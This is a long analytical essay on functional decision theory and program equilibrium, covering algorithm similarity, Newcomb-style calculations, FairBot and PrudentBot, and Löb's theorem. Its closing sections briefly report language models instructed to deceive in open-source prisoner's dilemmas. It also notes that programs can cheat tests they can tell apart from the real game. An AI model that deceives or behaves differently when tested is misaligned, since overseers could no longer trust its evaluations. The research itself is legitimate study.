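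A gradual version is more attractive, and one of Demski's examples suggests how it might work. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Demski supposes that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale helps explain why one of them, now facing the boxes, takes both. If we imagine this person one-boxing instead, perhaps we should imagine the other readers one-boxing too. That change might be too small to affect the prediction, but it is a case of partial dependence on an agent the predictor has never examined. Demski also says he would be content to two-box against some weak predictors, although he shares MacAskill's concern that FDT does so too often.

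### Brothers, near-copies and successive models

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed MacAskill's objection in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* and shifted its emphasis to agents that are similar but not identical. If my decision algorithm returned something different, would my brother's do so too? Would the algorithm of an almost exact copy of me? If the algorithm of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, returned something different, would that of its successor, Claude Opus 4.7? Bentham's Bulldog thinks these questions have no answers. If so, FDT would give no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem, the problem it is best known for, because the predictor presumably doesn't run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm.

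The obvious way to get an answer is to ask what the agent would expect the other system to do once the agent learned its own algorithm's output. As the blogger points out, this turns FDT into a form of EDT, so the agent would abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Counting only news about other algorithms would exclude the lesion, which isn't an algorithm, but it wouldn't always prevent this result. Suppose the lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks for it, damages the health of anyone who has it, and makes them more likely to smoke. The bad news is then about an algorithm, so the agent abstains again.

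According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores both irrelevant resemblances, such as telling similar jokes, and the correlation between the agents' final decisions. The blogger can't see what such a measure could be based on, and doubts that one measure is better than all the others. In a footnote, the blogger makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are 100% correlated.

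This complaint is different from MacAskill's and more serious. We can easily tell that two successive AI models don't compute the same function, because they surely give different outputs for many inputs. The same is true of two brothers. But knowing this isn't enough for an FDT agent to decide what to do, because two systems can differ on some inputs and still be linked in the decision that matters. Levinstein and Soares had already conceded that they have no full theory of similarity, and a better definition of "same algorithm" would not supply one.

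An agent can sometimes choose without a precise measure. In the simple model above, s must exceed 0.001 for one-boxing to be better with the standard sums. An agent that can only place s between 0.1 and 0.9 still knows that it should take one box. If the transparent box holds $600,000, the threshold is 0.6, and the same estimate doesn't settle the choice. So an imprecise s leaves FDT's advice open in some problems but not in others, as imprecise probabilities do in any other theory. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that the agent shouldn't use even a rough s until somebody explains what it measures. If s is only a correlation, the agent is following EDT. This reply seems right, which would mean that FDT hasn't yet justified its advice about near-copies, though exact copies are a different matter.

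Bentham's Bulldog also presents a paradox. Someone is psychologically identical to me until we play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, and then they defect. Since they defected, I should defect. But if I defect, we run the same algorithm, so I should cooperate. But if I cooperate, we run different algorithms, so I should defect. I don't know what the other player did, so my decision isn't a response to theirs. The puzzle is about what I have most reason to do given all the facts.

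The argument changes what it holds fixed halfway through. If the other player defects and we share a decision function and an input, then I will defect too. According to FDT, we would both have done better if the function had returned "cooperate", but this doesn't mean I would do better by cooperating alone. If I could cooperate while the other player defects, then we never shared the function, however alike we were beforehand, and FDT has no reason to recommend cooperation on the basis of a shared function. Which case we are in doesn't depend on what I judge best. The example does show that a shared psychological past is not enough to establish a shared function, unless that past fully determines how each of us will respond.

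### Do the other theories need the same facts?

The remaining replies are meant to show that FDT's critics have the same problem. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski repeats Yudkowsky's earlier point that CDT also takes the structure of a problem as given and doesn't explain how the agent learned it. Demski also isn't sure that causes are easier to discover than FDT's dependences. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation make the same choices it makes. The robot may find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers and have no effect on each other.

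This is a fair point about what a naive learner would conclude, but it doesn't show that the learner would be right. Demski admits that ordinary methods for finding causes would produce such dependences by accident, and that FDT may lack a principled basis for them. CDT's supporters also have a better reply than he allows, since they can separate the two computers, change what one of them does, and see whether the other changes.

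Demski also made a more ambitious argument. Physics is ultimately mathematics, he held, so a causal decision theorist who asks what would happen if a physical event had gone differently is also asking what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. Another commenter replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically, suppose that its state suddenly changed, and calculate what follows without supposing that any mathematics is false. Demski agreed and said that he no longer endorsed the argument.

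Demski's argument from consciousness doesn't depend on physics. Many people think that whether an animal or a machine suffers depends on which computations it runs. If there is no fact about which computations those are, then on their view there is no fact about whether it suffers. Demski asks what account of consciousness MacAskill would give instead. He adds that he needs facts about which computations a system runs anyway, to reason about his own place in the world, for instance if he might be one of several copies.

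MacAskill can avoid this argument by denying that minds are computations, and it has little force for anyone who already doubts that they are. It is stronger for someone who accepts that claim, but it shows only that they need facts about computation, not that such facts exist. It may also require fewer of these facts than FDT does. To say that a brain is in pain, we need an account of what the brain itself is doing, and Chalmers designed his account for that. An FDT agent also needs to know which other systems, including those that only resemble it, would have behaved differently if its own function had, and by how much.

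Demski's last reply is that a Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities, is used to some indeterminacy. Reasonable people can assign different probabilities to the same problem, so neither EDT nor CDT gives a single answer until someone supplies the probabilities. FDT's dependences could be subjective in the same way, as part of how an agent sees its problem. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse, and that already having many ways to go wrong doesn't justify adding more. He also says that the lack of an account of FDT's impossible suppositions is so serious that it would seem damning if another theory could avoid the difficulty. He thought at the time that no theory could. His reason in CDT's case was the argument from physics, which he later gave up.

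## The view that sameness is relative to the decision at hand

An agent facing a particular choice needs to know whether another system's behaviour matches its own in that decision, and two systems could match in one decision but not in another. The agent may not need a general account of when two algorithms are the same.

In July 2026, a writer who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist used this idea to answer MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog. The writer's proposal, pragmatic FDT, doesn't define sameness between algorithms, which the writer describes as a plan to "retreat and declare victory".

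### The four steps

A pragmatic FDT agent decides as follows.

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it. This is the baseline.
2. It searches for likely isomorphisms between its own decision process and parts of the world. An isomorphism is a relabelling of inputs and outputs that turns one function into the other.
3. For each isomorphism, it looks for the best input-output map, assuming that when it chooses a map for itself, it also sets the matching map in the other process. It weights the result by the probability that the isomorphism is real. If it isn't, the world behaves as CDT assumed and takes no notice.
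4. It adopts the best map it has found if that map beats the baseline. Otherwise it performs the CDT act.

An agent can be isomorphic to another and gain nothing from knowing it. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. If CDT already tells an agent to hunt the stag, the agent gains nothing by learning that the other hunter is its copy, so it stays with the CDT baseline.

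The agent must also be able to carry out the map it picks. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she looks sure to pay him once they reach town. Her ideal output might be "look trustworthy", but few people can fake that. She may have to settle for becoming willing to pay, perhaps by dwelling on how grateful she is.

To define an isomorphism, let f be the agent's function and g the other system's. Let α be an invertible relabelling that turns f's inputs into g's, and let β do the same for outputs. The two functions are isomorphic if, for every input x,

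g(α(x)) = β(f(x)).

In words, relabelling the input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling the output. If the agent adopts a new map f′, then under the assumption in step 3, the other system will compute β(f′(α⁻¹(y))) for each of its inputs y.

MacAskill's two calculators meet this definition, because α can leave every sum unchanged while β reverses the sign. We can apply the definition without deciding what the foreigners mean by a minus sign.

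### Newcomb's problem with an uncertain match

Let M = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000, and let q be the probability that the prediction tracks the agent's choice, as it would if the predictor ran a simulation of the agent. We also need an assumption about what the opaque box holds if the prediction doesn't track the choice. The simplest is that the predictor expects the CDT act and leaves the box empty. The baseline, taking both boxes, is then worth K. One-boxing is worth qM, so it wins when

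q > K/M = 0.001.

Suppose instead that the box is full with probability b if the prediction doesn't track the choice, and that the agent uses the same b for its baseline. Two-boxing then has a baseline value of bM + K, while one-boxing is worth qM + (1 − q)bM. One-boxing wins when

q > K / (M(1 − b)).

| b | q needed for one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |

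This result is odd because the baseline gives a two-boxer a probability b of getting the million even if the prediction tracks the choice, in which case the box would be empty. If the agent values two-boxing with the same weights it uses for one-boxing, two-boxing is worth K + (1 − q)bM, and the threshold is 0.001 whatever b is. With b = 0.9 and q = 0.005, an agent following the four steps takes both boxes, although one-boxing is worth $4,000 more by its own probabilities. The fault seems to be in step 4 rather than in the whole idea. The agent should recalculate the baseline for each isomorphism before comparing.

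The threshold from the corrected comparison agrees with the one in the first section. If the predictor tosses a coin whenever her prediction doesn't track the choice, she is right with probability p = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 0.001 corresponds to p = 0.5005.

### Matching on part of the inputs

An isomorphism need not cover everything two systems do. Two calculators may be isomorphic in the
functions they share, even if one has a key that the other lacks. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a very low offer and to nothing else. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against its copy could match every detail of its thoughts to the copy's, but it only needs to know that they will both cooperate or both defect.

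Of the four networks that play Newcomb's problem, the threshold network and the summing network make the same choice for every p at the standard sums. An agent with $1,000 in its transparent box could therefore treat them as the same, but not if the box held $600,000, because the threshold network doesn't respond to the change in the amount.

This view is close to the choices view but covers a smaller domain. It also ignores internal steps, and pragmatic FDT counts bubble sort and quicksort as isomorphic, along with any two chess engines that always pick the same move. But it allows relabelling, which the choices view doesn't mention. It also implies that, for most pairs of agents, the question "do they have the same decision theory?" has no answer until someone says which decision is at stake. Greta and Fiona are an exception because they match in every decision.

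It can be hard to tell which inputs belong to that decision. In the discussion below *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a commenter describes a human playing the prisoner's dilemma against a machine. The machine has cooperated with several FDT agents, which also cooperated. The human cooperates after working out that an FDT agent would, but the machine defects because it has worked out that the human would cooperate either way. The human's one observed choice matched those of the FDT agents, but the machine's choice depended on what the human would have done if the machine had been going to defect.

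### Cheap relabellings

A match is easier to find by accident when it has to cover fewer inputs. In a single Newcomb problem, the agent has one input and two possible outputs. Suppose it is about to take one box, and a coin landed heads yesterday. If we pair "one box" with heads and "both boxes" with tails, the coin satisfies the definition.

More inputs don't solve the problem if we can relabel them however we like. If somebody shuffled the table network's answers at random, the new table would give absurd advice, but it would still be isomorphic to the old one, because some relabelling of the inputs undoes the shuffle.

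Pragmatic FDT relies partly on step 4 to exclude such cases. To exploit an isomorphism, the agent must understand the other system's inputs and outputs and how they affect its own utility. Nobody has suggested a match of this kind between a person's brain and the US economy. That is a reasonable answer to MacAskill's example, but it doesn't exclude the coin. Anyone can understand a coin, and an agent that had bet heavily on heads would want its choice to have settled the toss. An isomorphism isn't more likely to be real because the agent would benefit from it. An agent that considers thousands of candidates and adopts the one it expects to gain the most from will tend to pick one whose probability it has overestimated.

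A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* suggested a better test. Two calculators run the same algorithm, in the sense that matters, if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. Someone who knows that the ordinary calculator shows 7336 can write down −7336 without doing the addition. The coin fails the test because we had to look at it before we could pair its sides with the agent's options. The shuffled table also fails, because undoing the shuffle takes a list about as long as the table. The commenter concedes that the test works only for programs that are hard enough to run for a shortcut to be noticeable. But an agent that is still deciding doesn't yet know its own output, so it can use the test to find copies of itself.

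The discussion also gives an example of twins who run different code. One sits in a red room and runs code written in the programming language C. The other sits in a blue room and runs the same program translated into an invented language, c, which is C with the meanings of capital and small letters exchanged. Suppose the first twin cooperates. If we swap "red" and "blue" throughout the full record of its computation, the result is still a correct run of the program, so the program also cooperates in the blue room. Translating from C to c never changes what a program does, so the second twin cooperates too. The same reasoning applies if the first twin defects.

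This is a good way to establish a match because it shows that the twins choose alike without relying on statistics or assuming anything about which choice they make. It works only because the program treats red and blue alike, and the agent must know enough about both programs to prove that.

### Whether "likely true" brings dependence back

The definition compares f and g as they are, but step 3 depends on what g would do if the agent adopted another map. This brings back subjunctive dependence, which pragmatic FDT was supposed to avoid. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the term to mean identical results "even counterfactually".

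Its treatment of a genetic predictor suggests that it can't. Suppose the predictor checks only for a gene that has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. Pragmatic FDT recommends taking both boxes, because nobody could confirm an isomorphism between the decision and the gene. Its author says we would need to see the gene change depending on the agent's decision to confirm one. This would test whether the gene depends on the decision, so "likely true" seems to mean that the dependence is likely.

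Even so, the proposal gives advice on finding the dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares did not. It recommends comparing code, searching for inputs on which two systems give different answers, and running randomised trials of anyone who claims to predict people. Varying the problem is especially useful. At p = 0.9, an agent that follows the inequality from the first section takes one box if the sure sum is $1,000 and both boxes if it is $900,000. A simulation of the agent would change its answer too, but the gene would stay the same. The same test could be used on a stranger who arrived at the agent's function independently, whereas giving the agent new code would tell us nothing about the stranger.

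The impossible suppositions are harder to avoid. If the agent is a fixed program, it has only one input-output map, but step 3 involves supposing that it has a different one. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) uses the term "computational logical counterfactual" for the supposition that a program returns something it doesn't, and argues that no such counterfactuals exist. jessicata concludes that FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares defined it, is ill-defined and that nobody will be able to formalise it adequately.

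Pragmatic FDT sketches an answer, which is to stop the agent from reasoning far enough to reach a contradiction. The agent varies its own map and the matching one, using fixed rules about what counts as a likely isomorphism, and leaves everything else alone. A CDT agent similarly varies its act without considering what would have had to cause it. The paper acknowledges that a predictor could defeat this method by rewarding the agent for choosing its second-best option instead of its best.

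This doesn't get rid of counterpossibles. It amounts to a rule that FDT's arrows should run from the agent's function to every process that matches it. The rule won't satisfy someone who thinks there must be a fact about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, but someone who only wants a procedure that earns money can judge it by its results.

By that standard, the rule gives up some of what made FDT attractive. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that a predictor can do well without representing the agent's algorithm. For example, she might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that he will struggle to leave the box behind. Pragmatic FDT recommends two-boxing against predictors who rely on genes or nationality, and usually against a shrewd human judge as well. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never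 seemed to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction. His objection is fair if the reason to one-box is simply that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but less so if the reason is that the prediction responds to the choice.

### Uncertainty over functional equivalence

The probability q resembles an older suggestion from a commenter on DragonGod's post *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate*. DragonGod complained that FDT is really an "algorithmic decision theory", and thought it would treat quicksort and mergesort as different because their steps differ. The commenter replied that a good decision theory should recognise agents that compute the same function by different steps. The commenter also asked whether, when functions are merely correlated, we could treat the correlation as uncertainty over functional equivalence, or over input-output maps.

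The two versions of this suggestion give different results when we already know that the functions differ. The threshold and summing networks don't compute the same function, but they agree in about 76% of the table's cases, and an agent with uncertainty over input-output maps can take account of that. An agent that knows which case it faces can do better still by asking whether the networks agree in that case.

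However, a rate of agreement is a poor substitute for q. A machine that always takes both boxes agrees with the summing network in about 75% of cases, almost as often as the threshold network does, but only because "both boxes" is usually the right answer. An agent that set q to 0.75 for this machine would greatly overestimate how much the machine's choice varies with its own.

Another commenter in the same discussion made a related point. If we face a predictor whose workings we can't see, only the correlation matters. But input-output maps don't explain how to learn about that correlation, or how far one agent's choice logically depends on another's. To estimate both, we usually consider which computations the other system might be running. So even in a theory that defines a match by inputs and outputs, internal steps are often the best evidence about whether the match will hold in untested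 cases.

### A thousand numbered agents

Some decisions require agents to share more than one choice. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can't communicate or choose at random. Each can do nothing or pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. If all the agents have the same observations, they either all volunteer and lose $1 each or all do nothing and get nothing, so they should all do nothing.

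Now suppose each agent can see its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. There are two natural ways to match one agent's inputs with another's. The first keeps the numbers fixed, so that one agent's answer for number 8 corresponds to every other agent's answer for number 8. The agents can then all adopt the map "volunteer only if your number is 1", which is worth about $999,000 to each agent before it learns its number. The second pairs whatever number one agent sees with whatever number another sees, so that agent 7's answer for number 7 corresponds to agent 8's answer for number 8. With this relabelling, the agents are back in the original problem, and nobody volunteers.

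If every agent relies on the second relabelling, they all do nothing, which makes the relabelling true because their choices then match whatever their numbers are. So the agents can't choose between the relabellings by asking which is likely to be true. Step 4 favours the first because it gives them higher expected utility, but only if they calculate this before they look at their numbers. Once agent 1 has seen its number, it would prefer a map on which agent 2 volunteers. Agent 2 would prefer one on which somebody else does, and if they all reason this way, nobody volunteers.

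The four steps don't specify when the agent should do this calculation, and the timing also matters in mechanical blackmail. Before any letter arrives, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000(1 − q), assuming the blackmailer still sends the letter whenever her prediction doesn't track the agent. Paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better when q is above 0.999. After the letter arrives, refusing costs $1,000,000 for certain, so the agent pays. Pragmatic FDT says that the agent falls back on CDT when others try to use predictions to extort it, but CDT agents pay in this problem.

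The commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, who had noticed the general difficulty, would like a way for an agent to judge, for one decision only, whether others are "close enough" for cooperation to be the right shared choice. But such a method would only improve Wei Dai's original theory. It wouldn't let the agents optimise a whole policy together, as the revised theory does. To do that, they must match on inputs that only the others will see and break ties the same way.

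## Whether an agent should cooperate with a different program that chooses alike

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent cooperates because it expects its twin's choice to match its own. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. Suppose the other player is instead an alien whose decision algorithm is completely different, but who makes the same choice as the agent with probability 0.9. If one agent's choice can depend on another's only when they share an algorithm, the agent should defect, as it would against a stranger. But if choosing alike is enough, it should treat the alien as a slightly unreliable twin and cooperate.

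### An alien that matches nine times in ten

Let r be the probability that the two choices match, and suppose r is the same whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating is then worth r × 1,000,000, and defecting is worth

r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000.

For r = 0.9, that is $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting. Cooperating is better whenever r is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

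Suppose instead that the alien's choice does not depend on the agent's, and that the alien cooperates with probability c. The expected payoff is $1,000,000c from cooperating and $1,000,000c + $1,000 from defecting, so defecting gains $1,000 for every value of c.

The agent can't determine from the figure of 0.9 which of these sums to do. An FDT agent playing a CDT agent can be certain that their choices will match, because the CDT agent always defects and the FDT agent, knowing this, defects too. But if the FDT agent cooperated, the CDT agent would still defect, so their choices would differ and the FDT agent would get nothing.

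Even a match that holds for both choices may be only statistical. Suppose a gene inclines some players towards cooperation, and the organisers pair players who have the same version of it. Cooperating is then evidence that the alien will cooperate, so an EDT agent does the first sum and cooperates, while a CDT agent does the second and defects. An FDT agent should treat the gene like the smoking lesion and defect too, unless the alien's choice also matches the agent's for some other reason, such as the alien having worked out what the agent would do.

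The online exchange about FDT's name concerned this case. The person who raised it thought one should definitely cooperate with the alien, but couldn't see how a theory built on logical dependence would imply this. One commenter replied that agreement on a large share of all possible inputs implies almost nothing about this game. The agreement would matter more if the 0.9 were weighted mostly toward the agent's actual input, and if the alien had received the same input.

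The participant in MIRI's discussions who had suggested the name "functional" replied with an example. Alice follows a theory like FDT, Bob is an alien, and they exchange source code. If Alice can verify that Bob, given her code, does whatever she does, then the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so she cooperates. She doesn't need to see his code if she has another good reason to be confident about how he would respond to each of her choices. The questioner wasn't satisfied, because two algorithms that merely happen to be correlated don't seem to have the dependence that the FDT papers define. Under every decision theory, Alice should consider what Bob would do if she chose differently, but the theories differ on what that means.

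The questioner seems to be right about a 0.9 rate of agreement alone. The reply assumes that Alice knows how Bob would respond to each choice, and she can't infer that from the rate. The claim about copies in *notes on can you control the past*, that "you" refers to every instance of your algorithm and not to a single body, doesn't help here because the alien isn't an instance of your algorithm. Exchanging source code does help, because Alice can then examine how Bob's program responds to hers.

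### Tables filled on purpose and by luck

Two lookup tables show why even a perfect match in choices isn't enough to justify cooperating. An engineer makes the first before the game by compiling a record of the agent's choices, like the record of Fiona's, and uses it in place of the twin. She fills in the second by tossing a coin for each answer, and by luck every toss matches the answer the agent's function gives.

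None of the three readings of what twins share (one output, a whole function, or an algorithm) distinguishes between these tables. Both tables give the agent's output in this game and match its function on every problem in the list, but neither runs its algorithm, since neither weighs the options. So an agent that required only a shared output or function would cooperate with both tables, and one that required a shared algorithm would defect against both.

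Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of subjunctive dependence do separate the compiled table from the accidental one. The compiled table is like the scribe who writes down what a calculator shows. If the agent's function had returned "defect", the engineer would have written "defect", so the agent should cooperate and take $1,000,000. The accidental table matches the function only by chance, like the two calculators that both happen to be pink. The coin would have landed the same way whatever the function returned, so defecting gains $1,000. This advice seems right, and it means that none of the three readings is a complete account of dependence. The compiled table depends on the agent's function because of where its entries came from.

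An agent could rarely be sure that it faced a table that matched its choices by accident. A table with one row matches by luck half the time, so agreement in a single game is almost no evidence that something connects the two systems. For a table with 101,000 rows, like the one for Newcomb's problem, the chance is about one in 10^30,404, so a long run of agreement is excellent evidence of a connection.

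### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have a formal version of Alice and Bob's exchange. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and the programs cooperate or defect on the players' behalf. The rules let a program use that code in any way. One example, from AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), is a program that cooperates only if the fifth character of the other's code is an "a", though a player would have no reason to submit it. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

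The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, with a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits the idea to papers from the 1980s by McAfee and Howard. If both players submit this program, each gets $1,000,000. A player who submits a different program instead faces a defector and gets at most $1,000, so both submitting it is an equilibrium.

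Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and object that it defects against nearly every program it should cooperate with. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. CliqueBot requires the same text, which is stricter than requiring the same algorithm. One could give it a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

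### A proof instead of a copy

Barasz and colleagues' solution is FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

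Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it might seem that neither would ever find a proof. They do find one, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The notation □P means "PA proves P". Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if □P, then P", then PA proves P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

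1. By the definition of the two programs, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, A and B are both true.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately. So □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Putting the last two steps together, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. PA can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, then "if □P, then P" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

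The argument does not depend on the two FairBots being alike. They can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common to prove the steps above.

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, might search for a proof forever, so it isn't quite a computer program. Critch's version looks only at proofs up to some length k. Two such programs cooperate once k is large enough, though one might expect a chain of proofs about proofs to soon exceed any limit and lead them to defect. To show this, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

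Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked this result in the proof assistant Lean (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). They also settled an open question about CupodBot, which is bounded FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Exchanging the two words in a proof gives another proof of the same length, so exchanging them in both players' programs reverses both players' choices. When bounded FairBot plays CupodBot, this exchange turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. Likewise, if k is large enough for two bounded FairBots to cooperate, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default.

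An agent should not cooperate with another program merely because the two match after relabelling. FairBot and CupodBot are the same program with the labels exchanged, much like MacAskill's two calculators. Pragmatic FDT would count them as isomorphic, and an agent can learn something about one from the other. But an agent that knows the other player will do the opposite of whatever it does should defect, which earns $1,001,000 instead of nothing.

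### Cooperating without computing the same function

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. That wastes $1,000, because CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for the proof about DefectBot in a slightly stronger system, PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. The programs choose as follows.

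| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | cooperates | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, although they treat CooperateBot differently and so compute different functions. An agent that cooperated only with programs that made all the same choices as it did would defect against PrudentBot.

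Programs that don't search for proofs can also cooperate with each other. If two programs each ran the other and copied its choice, the simulations would never end. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating how the other program would play against it and copying the result. When two of them meet, each round of simulation has a chance ε of stopping, so with ε = 0.01 the chain is about 100 rounds long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. A player who submits DefectBot against this program gets $1,001,000 one time in a hundred and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $11,000, so cooperating is much better.

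Oesterheld shows that this program cooperates with FairBot and PrudentBot, and with a fourth program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so will the other". Every pair of these four is an equilibrium. The proofs again rely largely on Löb's theorem. When FairBot meets the simulating program, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulator does, and the simulator cooperates if FairBot does, so PA proves that the simulator cooperates. FairBot searches for proofs and the simulator runs code, so they have hardly any steps in common.

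This tolerance has a limit. To cooperate with the simulator, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot must accept a proof that its opponent *probably* defects against DefectBot. With ε = 0.01, a PrudentBot that requires a probability above 0.99 will defect against the simulator, which then almost always defects too.

### Rice's theorem

Requiring the same function would also set a test that nobody can always carry out. Suppose a program called LateBot receives an opponent's code, n characters long, and runs a fixed program P for n steps. LateBot defects if P stops within those steps and cooperates otherwise. If P never stops, LateBot makes the same choice as CooperateBot against every opponent. If P stops after a billion steps, the two programs disagree about every opponent with at least a billion characters of code. So anyone who could always tell whether two programs compute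 the same function could also tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s, generalises this. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Computing the same function as FairBot is such a property.

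"Cooperates with FairBot" is one too, so the theorem also applies to the narrower question that FairBot tries to answer. But that question is often easy in practice. Running P for 500 steps shows what LateBot will do against an opponent with 500 characters of code, even if nobody will ever know whether LateBot and CooperateBot always agree. FairBot also doesn't need an answer for every opponent. It defects if it fails to find a proof, so it may miss a chance to cooperate, but nobody can exploit it.

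### Seeing less than the whole code

Few real-world agents can read each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only one number, which measures how differently the two programs make the present decision. Suppose each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if its number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, with different noise for each player.

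If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers her program's threshold to 0.9, it will defect 20% of the time, because the number it receives rises by 0.1 while its threshold falls by 0.1. With the twin dilemma's payoffs, this gains her $200 on average. But the other program also receives a higher number and now defects 10% of the time, which costs her $100,000 on average. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although neither program has any information about the other's code except this number. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, if both thresholds are 0 or lower. Neural networks that started from random settings usually learned to defect in games of this kind. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

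The signal works because it changes when a player changes her program. If the signal is always the same number, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game, and both players defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove this more generally for cases where each player can always switch to a program that makes either choice without changing what the other player sees. In these cases, any equilibrium in which players don't randomise has the same outcome as one in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect.

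They apply this to testing a program from the outside. If the other player sees only a program's behavior on a set of test inputs, the program's owner can change what it does on every other input without being noticed. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't tell the real game from a test. The alien's 0.9 has the same weakness if it comes from a record of earlier games, because defecting now wouldn't change that record.

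In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues found that when programs had more information about each other, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread. One of their programs is a version of FairBot that receives only the probabilities of facing each possible opponent. It cooperates if its opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with if identified. Unlike FairBot, it can cooperate with a defector, because its actual opponent may be one of the other programs.

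### Language models as players

Language models can now play both versions of the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

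The models had to predict behaviour against one opponent, which is closer to what FairBot checks than to whether two programs always agree. A model playing the twin dilemma might predict this accurately and cooperate only with programs it expected to cooperate. If it was right 84% of the time about both cooperators and defectors, a cooperative program would earn $840,000 on average against it and a defecting one $161,000. Cooperation can therefore be the better choice even when the prediction is far less certain than a proof.

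Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and each copy could read the other's previous program. Some copies had instructions to deceive when it would benefit them, but their programs didn't score substantially higher than their opponents' programs.

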